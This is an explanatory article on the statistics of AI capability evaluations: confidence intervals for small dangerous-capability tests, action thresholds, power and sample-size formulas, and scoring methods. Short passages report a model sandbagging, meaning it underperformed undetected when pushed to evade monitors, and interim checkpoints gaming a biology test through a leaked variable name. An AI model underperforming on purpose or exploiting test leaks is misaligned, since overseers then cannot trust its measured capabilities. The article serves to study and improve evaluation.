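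In the extreme case, all the attempts are at a single task. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one simulated company network, Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. This establishes with 95% confidence that the model succeeds against this network at least 78% of the time, but it is only one data point about company networks in general.

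### What does a score of zero rule out?

If a checkpoint's true pass rate is p and the tasks are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 40 tasks, this is 5% when p is 7.2%, so zero successes rule out only true rates above about 7% at 95% confidence. (The table above gives 8.8% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.) The one-sided limit is approximately 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 tasks without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. With that many tasks, developers need ways to sample answers in bulk.

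A 7% success rate can be dangerous because someone with bad intentions can try many targets. A model with a 7% chance of success against each of 30 independent targets has about an 89% chance of succeeding against at least one.

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for OpenAI, calls the hardest challenges in its FrontierCyber suite "Elite". GPT-5.5 solved none of 12, which leaves rates of up to 22% possible. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of nine, which raises that limit to 28%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved none of seven, which raises it to 35%. The evidence that models can't solve Elite challenges thus weakened even though the models improved. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

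Repeated failures on a single task, like repeated successes, are weak evidence about performance on other tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy. This is evidence that it rarely, if ever, breaks into that network, but a slightly easier network could give a very different result.

### "Not above the threshold" and "below the threshold"

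Suppose a developer's action level is 30% and a checkpoint solves 8 of 40 tasks, or 20%. That result doesn't suggest that the checkpoint's true score is above 30%, but it doesn't show that the true score is below 30% either, because a checkpoint with a true score of exactly 30% would solve eight or fewer tasks in 11% of tests.

To show that, the developer has to assume the checkpoint is above the level unless the evidence shows otherwise. To keep the chance of clearing a checkpoint whose true score is 30% or more to at most 5%, the developer can accept no more than six successes in 40 tasks. A checkpoint with a true score of 20% would pass only 29% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the true score would have to be about 12% with 40 tasks, or about 24% with 400.

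The choice of rule also affects what developers gain from a small test. If they act only when a score is significantly above the level, a smaller test makes an alarm less likely, even when the danger is real. If they instead have to show that the score is below the level, a smaller test makes it harder to clear a harmless checkpoint, which gives them a reason to add tasks.

A safety margin makes the second rule stricter. Developers might believe that serious risk starts at a true score of 30%, but suspect that their test underestimates the model by up to 10 points. They would have to show that the score on the test is below 20%. With 40 tasks, this allows at most three successes, and a checkpoint with a true score of 10% would pass only 42% of the time. The size of the margin depends on a judgement about the quality of the test, which the 40 results can't supply.

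One of OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra fell almost exactly on this boundary. It has 108 questions about what went wrong in laboratory procedures, and its indicative threshold is 54%, the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with PhDs. The model scored 41.4%, or 45.4% if the questions it refused are counted as correct. The Wilson interval around the adjusted score runs from 36% to 55% and so includes the threshold, but a one-sided test with a 5% error rate would just exclude it. The threshold is also uncertain because it comes from only 19 people. This uncertainty didn't change the outcome, because the model exceeded the thresholds on three of OpenAI's other biology tests and the company already treated it as highly capable in biology.

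A statement about how much a model has changed can be mistaken for one about how capable it is. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, describes mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities. It calls the model highly capable in the same sentence, and the comparison is not a finding that the model is below any danger level.

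When OpenAI assessed Astra's hacking ability before release, it put the burden of proof on showing that a dangerous capability was absent. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. Several weeks later, *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests showed the model did meet the definition of Critical. A developer that waited for proof of the capability would have lost those weeks of work on protections.

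### The size of real dangerous-capability tests

Many dangerous-capability tests have fewer than 40 tasks. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, compiled tables of the tests each company had run. Anthropic's hacking challenges for Claude Opus 4 came in sets of 4, 8, 9, 15, 22 and 39. Google DeepMind's challenges for Gemini 2.5 Pro included two sets of 13, one of 3, and 50 newer challenges. OpenAI gave o3 a set of 100. A later table from the institute lists 23 private challenges for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and five simulated network attacks for GPT-5.

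OpenAI's 2026 system cards include both small task sets and some much larger ones. The table below gives the Wilson interval around a score of 50% and the 95% upper confidence bound on the true pass rate when a model passes no tasks. Both assume independent tasks with one attempt each.

| Test | Model | Tasks | Interval around 50% | Possible after zero successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network hacking | Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 15% to 85% | 53% |
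| Reverse engineering of programs | Claude Opus 4 | 8 | 22% to 78% | 31% |
| Recent browser-engine flaws | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 30% to 70% | 14% |
| Sandbox Bench (escaping restricted software) | GPT-6 Astra | 22 | 31% to 69% | 13% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Claude Opus 4 | 39 | 35% to 65% | 7% |
| Debugging of OpenAI's own research | GPT-6 Astra | 41 | 35% to 65% | 7% |
| Internal hacking challenges | GPT-5.6 | 63 | 38% to 62% | 5% |
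| Laboratory procedures | GPT-6 Astra | 108 | 41% to 59% | 3% |
| Virology troubleshooting | GPT-6 Astra | 322 | 45% to 55% | 0.9% |
| ExploitGym (turning known flaws into attacks) | GPT-6 Astra | 869 | 47% to 53% | 0.3% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% on the virology questions against a threshold of 31%, so a test a tenth of the size would probably have been enough to show that it exceeded the threshold. On the research-debugging test, it scored 78%, or 32 of 41, which OpenAI describes as below its threshold for high capability. The Wilson interval runs from 63% to 88%, so the score alone could establish that the model is below the threshold only if the threshold were close to 90%.

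The number of questions can also overstate how much information a test provides. One of OpenAI's tests has 156 questions, three about each of 52 laboratory protocols, and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% against a threshold of 36.4%. If all the questions are independent, the Wilson interval is roughly 41% to 56%, which is clearly above the threshold. If the model always gets all three questions about a protocol right or all three wrong, the test is equivalent to only 52 independent questions, and the interval widens to about 35% to 62%, which includes the threshold. The correct interval is somewhere between these two, and OpenAI could estimate it from its question-by-question results. SRE-Bench, in which models analyse compiled programs without their source code, has 262 items built from only 19 original programs.

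*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI had 21 private results for it from seven academics, an average of three each, and experiments from the same laboratory may well resemble each other.

### What no interval covers

Confidence intervals reflect random variation in which tasks are sampled and which answers the model gives. They leave out systematic errors, which would remain no matter how many times the developers repeated the test. In dangerous-capability tests, these errors can be much larger than the interval.

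How refusals are scored can change whether a model appears to reach a threshold. On a 60-question test of practical biology knowledge with a threshold of 80%, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% (Wilson interval 51% to 74%), or 90% (80% to 95%) if refusals count as correct. The first score puts the model clearly below the threshold, and the second puts it at or above it. More questions would narrow both intervals but wouldn't show which score reflects what the model knows.

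Weak prompting or poor tools can make a capable model fail. OpenAI calls its scores a lower bound on what its models can do, because better instructions, more time or further training might bring out more. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. When OpenAI's experts gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents, it wrote a working attack on a hardened browser. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. The targets may not have been comparable, but the contrast shows that a run of zeros in one set-up guarantees little about results in another.

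A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. If a checkpoint did this, its score would understate its capability, even if the score were precise and repeatable.

Contamination, by contrast, inflates scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known browser-engine flaws into attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI responded by building the set of 20 recent flaws in the table. This set has about half as many tasks, but the model was less likely to have seen the answers. GPT-6 Astra still did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws.

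Leaks in a test can affect some checkpoints and not others. In a test of protein binding, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told that exactly one did. OpenAI found that some interim checkpoints had worked this out from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". On a training curve, a higher score from using that clue could be mistaken for better knowledge of biology.

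Finally, a test may accurately measure the wrong thing. OpenAI used 550 tasks to test how well its models design DNA that binds to certain proteins, but it judged the designs with another AI model, BPNet, and nobody checked them in a laboratory. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because the company expects it to become harder to tell whether a model is getting better at biology or at reproducing BPNet's mistakes.

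## How many questions and repeats does it take to detect a change?

To find out whether a model has improved, developers subtract the old checkpoint's average score from the new one's. Before running the test, they can use the standard error of this difference to calculate how large the test needs to be.

### From standard error to sample size

Suppose both checkpoints answer the same n questions, K times each. On any one question, each checkpoint has some chance x of being right. The gap between the two chances varies from question to question, and the variance of that gap, ω², is the question noise in the comparison. The answer noise, σ², is the average of x(1 − x) for the old checkpoint plus the same average for the new one. Then:

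standard error of the difference = √((ω² + σ²/K) / n)

If the two true scores are equal, the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero 5% of the time. A team that announces a change only when the difference is larger than that has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

If the true score has changed by δ, the measured differences scatter around δ instead of zero. On a bell curve, 80% of results lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the threshold, so δ minus 0.84 standard errors must equal 1.96 standard errors. This gives the minimum detectable effect:

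δ = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ²/K) / n)

Solving for the number of questions gives:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²/K) / δ²

Because δ is squared, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. Raising power from 80% to 90% takes 34% more questions, and lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% takes 49% more. A team that only wants to detect improvements can use a one-sided test, which takes 21% fewer questions. A team that makes many comparisons during a run needs a stricter threshold for each one, and therefore more questions.

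Miller derives these formulas in a more general form and works through two examples. In the first, neither checkpoint has any answer noise, each checkpoint's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and the two sets of chances have a correlation of 0.5. He sets ω² to 1/9, so detecting a 3-point change takes 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² = 969 questions. But the 1/9 looks like a mistake. Each set of chances has a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so his formula gives ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, and 727 questions are enough.

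Miller's second example is a test with 198 questions, where each checkpoint also has answer noise of 1/6. Drawing ten answers to each question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5 (or from 12.9 to 6.8 with the corrected ω²). Drawing the same total number of answers from ten times as many questions, one per question, would lower it to about 4.2.

### Questions needed at a pass rate near 50%

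For right-or-wrong scores and one answer per question, a checkpoint with pass rate p has a total variance of p(1 − p), or 0.25 at 50%. If each checkpoint gets its own set of questions, the two variances add up to 0.5. If both get the same questions, the total is usually about half that, according to a rule of thumb from Wang. With 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the numbers are:

| True change | Questions per checkpoint, separate sets | Questions, same set for both |
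|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 49 |
| 10 points | 392 | 196 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 785 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 2,180 |
| 2 points | 9,810 | 4,910 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 19,600 |

Standard planning software gives nearly the same answers as the formula. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used G\*Power to plan a comparison between rates of 50% and 57%, which gave 796 observations per group. The formula gives 793 with the exact variances of those two rates. The paper treated 796 as a rough guide because the calculation assumes independent observations and the planned ones were repeated. The study used 1,000 prompts.

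Most capability tests are in the upper half of this table. The smallest change a 40-task test can detect is about 31 points if the two checkpoints get separate sets of tasks and 22 if they get the same set. With the same set, a 500-task test like SWE-bench Verified can detect a change of 6.3 points, and MMLU, with about 14,000 questions, can detect 1.2.

### Why the same questions give more precision

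A paired comparison cancels out the difficulty shared by the two checkpoints. In the formula, ω² is the variance of the old checkpoint's chances plus the variance of the new one's, minus twice their covariance. The more the same questions are hard for both checkpoints, the larger the covariance and the smaller ω².

Wang's rule of thumb is that the total variance of the difference is about p(1 − p), the same as the variance of one checkpoint's score. This follows from the U-shaped spread of difficulty, which splits one checkpoint's variance equally between question noise and answer noise. If two checkpoints are equally likely to answer each question correctly, the question noise cancels. Each checkpoint still contributes answer noise of half of p(1 − p), which adds up to p(1 − p) for the two. In Wang's data, the total stayed close to this value on most tests.

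Wang's rule also fits older data. Card and colleagues used how often ten strong models of the time agreed with each other to estimate minimum detectable effects for eight tests in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. On all eight, Wang's rule gives values equal to theirs or up to a fifth higher. For WNLI, which has 147 items, both methods give 5.3 points.

Wang notes an exception that affects early checkpoints. When models score close to chance on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, the noise is about as large as it would be for unrelated models. Two models that are mostly guessing produce results with little in common from question to question, so pairing does little to reduce the noise. Early in a training run, the column for separate sets is therefore the safer guide on such tests.

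With one answer per question, a paired comparison depends only on the questions that only one checkpoint gets right. Suppose that on a 500-question test, only the new checkpoint is right on 60 questions and only the old one is right on 40. The gain is 20 questions, or 4 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. Here that is 20/√100 = 2.0, just above the significance threshold of 1.96.

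This also gives developers an easy way to plan an evaluation. The total variance of the difference is the share of questions on which the checkpoints disagree, minus δ², and δ² is usually small enough to ignore. Near a 50% pass rate, Wang's rule in effect assumes that the checkpoints disagree on 25% of questions, while unrelated checkpoints would disagree on about 50%. A team that has tested any two earlier checkpoints can count their disagreements and use the measured share instead.

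Pairing requires question-by-question results, because two published averages aren't enough to calculate the covariance. It also requires both checkpoints to face the same task. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a planned experiment of her own in which one agent would have received the original of each code repository and the other a modified copy. She treated the pairing as invalid even though the tasks had the same names. A team that changes memory limits or graders between two checkpoints has the same problem.

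### Pass rates near 0% and 100%

The product p(1 − p) shrinks towards both ends of the scale, so a change of a given size is easier to detect there. Detecting a rise from 90% to 95% takes about 430 questions per checkpoint with separate sets, compared with 1,570 for a 5-point change near 50%. The estimates from Card and colleagues show the same effect. The smallest detectable gain was 0.55 points on QNLI, a GLUE test with 5,463 items and a best score of 97.5%. It was 0.67 points on MNLI, which had more items (9,796) but a lower best score (91.6%).

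Near the top of the scale, however, the remaining gains are small too. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, compare an improvement from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%. Both remove one error in twenty. By Wang's rule, detecting the first takes about 12,300 questions and detecting the second about 150,000, or 12 times as many. Bowman and Dahl estimate about a hundred times as many, which would be right if only δ changed, but the variance also falls by a factor of about eight. In general, if a model keeps removing the same fraction of its remaining errors, the number of questions needed rises roughly in inverse proportion to the error rate.

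Bowman and Dahl also suggest that a few thousand questions are enough to detect a change from 80% to 81%. With 3,000 questions, this would be true only if the two models disagreed on about 4% of them.

When pass rates are near zero, the bell curve is a poor approximation, and the formula underestimates the improvement needed to detect a change. Suppose an old checkpoint solves none of 40 tasks. A new checkpoint must solve at least six of them for an exact two-sided test to give a significant result, because five successes and no losses would happen by chance 6% of the time. To have an 80% chance of solving six, the new checkpoint needs a true pass rate of about 19%, while the formula gives 16%. Pairing doesn't help here, because the old checkpoint's results are the same on every task and so can't correlate with the new checkpoint's results.

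Sometimes a single success is enough to establish a capability. Wang observes that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. Similarly, one working attack on a hardened system proves that the checkpoint can carry out that attack. After the first few successes, measuring how much the success rate has risen still requires the usual number of questions and repeats.

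### Checkpoints from the same run

Nearly the same questions should be hard for two checkpoints saved a short time apart, so nearly all the noise in a comparison between them should be answer noise. The closest measurement is Wang's, for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Answer noise there had about 36 times the variance of question noise.

The table below applies this ratio to a 500-question test with a pass rate near 50%, where the total variance is 0.25 for K = 1 by Wang's rule. For comparison, the last column uses a standard-error ratio of 1 to 2, or a variance ratio of 1 to 4, which is roughly the upper end of what Wang typically found between different finished models on MATH500.

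| Repeats per question (K) | Detectable change, closely related checkpoints | Detectable change, different models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
| 2 | 4.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 3.3 points |
| 36 | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Unlimited | 1.0 points | 2.8 points |

For the closely related checkpoints, ten repeats lower the detectable change almost as much as using ten times as many questions, which would lower it to 2.0 points. For the different models, most of the benefit comes from the first five repeats.

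The effect is even more useful on small tests. If the ratio of 1 to 36 also holds on a 40-task test, ten attempts per task would lower the detectable change to about 8 points, compared with 31 points for a separate set of 40 tasks for each checkpoint and one attempt per task. With so few tasks, the true figure for ten attempts is probably somewhat higher.

Wang demonstrated the gain on real training curves. Run B scored above run A throughout, but with one answer per question the paired difference was only 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for significance. When he averaged each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors. A team that already tests every checkpoint can average this way without sampling extra answers, but it will know less precisely when a change happened.

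His figures for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, show how much pairing and averaging each contribute. They assume a 50% pass rate and a typical pair of models. The last column comes from the formula for 80% power.

| Comparison | Standard error | Difference needed for significance | Detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, one answer | 6 points | 11 points | 15 points |
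| Separate questions, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Same questions, one answer | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Same questions, many answers averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points | 3 to 6 points |

Averaging repeated answers barely reduces question noise if the checkpoints are tested on separate question sets, and testing them on the same questions barely reduces answer noise if each checkpoint answers only once. Using both methods together reduces the standard error by a factor of three to six.

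Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many full runs of SWE-bench Verified are needed to compare two coding agents. At a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Detecting 1 point would take eight runs for the least variable agent they tested and 51 for the most variable. These numbers match the formula with ω² set to zero, so they apply to the 500 tasks in the test and not to software repair in general. For closely related checkpoints, the change that 36 runs can detect is modestly larger on all tasks of the kind, at about 1.5 points, than on those 500, at about 1 point. For different models, the figure for all tasks of the kind would be about 3 points.

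None of these calculations include training noise. If each checkpoint's true score also fluctuates temporarily, with a standard deviation of half a point, the smallest lasting change that the 500-question test can detect with ten repeats rises from 2.2 points to 3.0. More repeats on the same two checkpoints could not bring it below about 2.2 points.

### Estimating the noise in advance

A team planning a test needs values for ω² and σ², which it can estimate from earlier checkpoints if it drew at least two answers per question. To estimate the answer noise, the team calculates the variance of the repeated answers' scores for each question, averages this over the questions, and adds the two checkpoints' results.

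The question noise, ω², is easy to overestimate. If a team averages five answers per question and then calculates the variance of the gaps between the two checkpoints' averages, it gets ω² + σ²/5. In the 500-question example, that is 0.055, while the true ω² is 0.007. The team has to subtract the leftover answer noise, σ²/5, or it will wrongly conclude that more repeats are pointless. Without this correction, Wang's estimates from five answers per question on MATH500 had a typical error of 70%, and adding questions did not improve them.

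Jarmak recommends that the team set δ to the smallest change that would alter a decision, not the change it hopes to see, and write it down before the results arrive. She also recommends adding a margin, because a small pilot can underestimate the noise. Calculating power afterwards from the observed difference is no use. It only restates the significance test, because a larger observed difference always gives higher power.

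### Dividing a budget between questions and repeats

A fixed number of answers can go to many questions once each or to fewer questions several times each. Suppose a team can afford B answers from each checkpoint, so n = B/K. Substituting this into the formula for the standard error gives:

variance of the difference = (Kω² + σ²) / B

The answer noise depends only on the total number of answers, while the question noise grows with K. If a new question uses no more of the budget than a repeat, the best choice is therefore to collect one answer each to as many questions as possible. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same result for a different measure of how models differ, and *CyclicJudge* (2026) derives it for tests graded by a panel of models. *CyclicJudge* also recommends spending the rest of the budget on repeats once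 the questions run out.

How much a poor division costs depends on the comparison. With 1,000 answers from each checkpoint and a pass rate near 50%, the detectable changes are:

| Division of 1,000 answers | Closely related checkpoints | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions once | 4.4 points | 4.4 points |
| 500 questions twice | 4.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 questions ten times | 4.9 points | 7.4 points |

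For closely related checkpoints, the choice hardly matters, so a team can use whichever arrangement is more convenient. However, a set of 100 questions may also miss a kind of skill that changed.

New questions usually do cost something to write and check. Let c be the cost of adding a question and a the cost of one round of answers to it, meaning one answer from every checkpoint that will take the test. The total cost is then n(c + Ka). For a fixed total, the variance is proportional to (ω² + σ²/K)(c + Ka), which multiplies out to:

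ω²c + σ²a + Kω²a + σ²c/K

The first two terms don't depend on K. The third rises with K and the fourth falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives:

best K = √((σ²/ω²) × (c/a))

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) give this formula for a single model's score in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* and measure the noise on 99 recent programming problems. They ran 16 models five times on each problem, with two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems, which leaves little answer noise for repeats to remove. Unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The variance from answer noise was about 0.28 times the variance from question noise, so a second answer per problem becomes worthwhile only when adding a problem takes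 several times the resources of generating an answer.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar pattern on MMLU. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to add questions first and, once no more were available, vary the wording of the prompt.

Both results are about the score of one model, where question noise is at its largest. In a comparison between closely related checkpoints, most of it cancels, and the best number of repeats is much higher:

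| Cost of a question, in rounds of answers | Best K for one model's score (ratio 0.28) | Best K for comparing closely related checkpoints (ratio 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 19 |
| 100 | 5 | 60 |

Teams should therefore prioritize adding questions when they mainly want to know whether a checkpoint has reached an action level, and adding repeats when they want to track changes during a run.

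A question also costs less relative to its answers when more checkpoints use it. If a question costs as much as 100 answers and two checkpoints take the test, the question costs as much as 50 rounds of one answer per checkpoint, and the best K is about 42. With 50 checkpoints, it costs as much as only two rounds, and the best K falls to 8 or 9.

K doesn't need to match the best value exactly. When the best value is 6, any K from 3 to 10 gives a standard error within about 3% of the minimum, while K = 1 gives one 23% above it. Zhou and colleagues also found in their data that the standard error changes little near the best K. They argue that the main reason to draw two or three answers per question on a test like theirs is to measure the two kinds of noise, which is impossible with only one answer.

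### When an underpowered test finds something

An underpowered test misses most real changes and, as in the 40-task example, exaggerates the ones it does find. Card and colleagues describe a 500-item test of two models that agree on 90% of items, where one is truly 2 points better than the other. The test has a power of about 25%, and the significant differences it finds are on average 1.9 times the true size, or nearly 4 points. With 2,000 items, the power rises to almost 80% and the exaggeration factor falls to 1.1. If the models agreed on 97.5% of items, 500 items would be enough for similar power.

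The measured change can also be in the wrong direction by chance. The next table is for a 500-question test with a pass rate near 50%, where both checkpoints answer every question once. The standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so a difference must be at least 4.4 points to count as significant.

| True gain | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant results | Share with the wrong sign |
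|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 6% | 5.3 points | 26% |
| 1 point | 7% | 5.3 points | 11% |
| 2 points | 15% | 5.5 points | 1.5% |
| 5 points | 61% | 6.4 points | less than 0.1% |
| 6.3 points | 80% | 7.0 points | less than 0.1% |

When the true gain is 2 points or less, the size of a significant result is almost useless for estimating the gain, because it mainly reflects the significance threshold. If the checkpoints really differ by half a point, about a quarter of significant results would have the wrong sign, and the team would believe that the model had got worse when it had improved, or the reverse. As power rises, wrong signs become rare well before it reaches 80%, but significant results go on exaggerating the difference for longer.

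The same thing happens when people notice a large difference without running a significance test. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks, scored from 0 to 1. One configuration led by 0.054 on average, because it was 0.300 ahead on one task. When she ran each configuration three more times, the lead shrank to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. The two configurations tied every time on the task that had produced the original lead.

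Calculating power in advance helps predict which findings will hold up. Card and colleagues tested this on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with a public leaderboard, by comparing each of 143 submissions with the one before it. They used results on one set of questions to estimate each comparison's power on a second set. Of the 19 submissions with an estimated power of at least 80%, 14 (74%) were significantly better than the previous submission on the second set, compared with three of the other 124.

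## Does the way answers are scored change how small a gain can be seen?

Suppose a checkpoint assigns a 5% probability to the correct answer to a question, and a later checkpoint assigns it 20%. If the developers score each checkpoint's most likely answer, and a wrong answer is still more likely than the correct one, both checkpoints score 0. If they draw one answer at random from each checkpoint, both answers are wrong 76% of the time. They would need about 70 sampled answers from each checkpoint to detect the change with 80% power.

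Language models produce text by calculating a probability for every possible next token. A team with access to those probabilities can read off the 5% and the 20% without sampling any answers.

### Scoring the probability of the correct answer

The most common score of this kind is bits-per-byte, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, per byte of text:

bits-per-byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / number of bytes in the correct answer

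P is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each calculated from the question and the tokens before it. Dividing by the length in bytes stops long answers from dominating the average. For the 14-byte answer "photosynthesis", the rise in P from 5% to 20% lowers the score from 0.31 to 0.17 bits-per-byte, where lower is better. The calculation involves no random draw, so it has no answer noise, but question noise and training noise remain.

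Heineman and colleagues compared bits-per-byte with the usual right-or-wrong scores on 30 benchmarks, using this ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = ((highest score − lowest score) / average score) / (standard deviation of one run's last checkpoints / average score)

The numerator compares the final scores of models trained with similar budgets on different text. If a benchmark's ratio is 2, the best and worst models are only two standard deviations of training noise apart.

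The signal-to-noise ratio also gives a rough idea of how small a gain can be seen. With 80% power, the smallest detectable gap between two single checkpoints is 2.80 × √2, or 3.96, standard deviations of this noise. Dividing 3.96 by the ratio expresses that gap as a share of the range between the best and worst models. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for right-or-wrong scoring and the second is for bits-per-byte. The ratios are for one-billion-parameter models. The last column is the share of pairs of training texts that 150-million-parameter models ranked in the same order as the larger models did.

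| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio | Detectable gap, as a share of the range | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.2 → 7.0 | over 100% → 57% | 46% → 77% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 → 41.8 | over 100% → 9% | 68% → 95% |
| Minerva MATH (competition maths) | 1.9 → 88.6 | over 100% → 4% | 51% → 90% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 6.6 → 44.8 | 60% → 9% | 83% → 95% |
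| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.8 → 14.9 | 34% → 27% | 74% → 95% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 → 8.8 | 94% → 45% | 73% → 73% |

With right-or-wrong scoring, choosing a training text by the small models' results on Minerva MATH or GSM8K was no better than chance. The gains from bits-per-byte were largest on tasks like these, which small models can hardly do. Bits-per-byte improved the agreement between small and large models on 90% of the benchmarks.

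However, Heineman and colleagues define this agreement using the same score to rank both the small and the large models. The 90% agreement on Minerva MATH therefore means that bits-per-byte in small models predicts bits-per-byte in larger ones. It doesn't show that the favoured training text produces a model that solves more problems. The range between the best and worst models also depends only on those two models, so one unusually bad training text can make a benchmark look more sensitive than it is.

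### Counting rare successes

If a program can check the answers, a team can also measure very low pass rates by sampling many answers to each question. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, introduced a method for this called PassUntil. For each question, the team draws an answer and checks it, and keeps going until r answers have passed. If this takes K answers in total, then:

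estimated pass rate = r / K

Easy questions need only a few answers, so most of the sampling goes to the hard ones. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and capped sampling at about 100,000 answers per question.

The expected number of answers is r divided by the true pass rate. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, two successes on a single question take about 20,000 answers. At 1 in 100,000, there is a 37% chance of reaching the limit without any success. Detecting a change takes far more answers, because a team needs about 33 successes from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting that the pass rate on one question has doubled. If the rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, that would take about half a million answers across the two checkpoints. Pooling successes over many questions reduces the number needed from each question.

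The estimate r/K is also too high on average. When successes are rare, it averages about twice the true rate with r = 2. With r = 1 and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, it averages about nine times the true rate, because an early success produces a huge overestimate. Averaging over questions doesn't remove this bias. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead does, but it requires r to be at least 2.

PassUntil also needs tasks that a model can't pass by guessing. On a four-option test, the 25% success rate from guessing would hide a gain of a few successes in 100,000. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "it", from a test in which models identify films from emoji.

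They used the method to predict the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model from those of models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They predicted a pass rate of 5.987% on the programming test HumanEval, and the model scored 5.990%. The close match was partly luck, since an average over 164 questions with one or two successes each has a sampling error of at least several percent of its value. Their HumanEval prediction for a second 2.4-billion-parameter model was 3% too high, and their prediction for the emoji test was 19% too high. Still, small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had measurable pass rates, some around 1 in 100,000, and these rose steadily with model size.

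Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes. More recent work samples repeatedly during training, usually with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. For a question with pass rate p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard way to estimate it from n answers of which c are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

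C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer.

During reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems by reinforcing its successful answers, pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose a checkpoint has a 5% chance of solving each question on a single attempt, and after further training it always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 50%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. A team that tracked only one of these metrics would miss either the gain or the loss.

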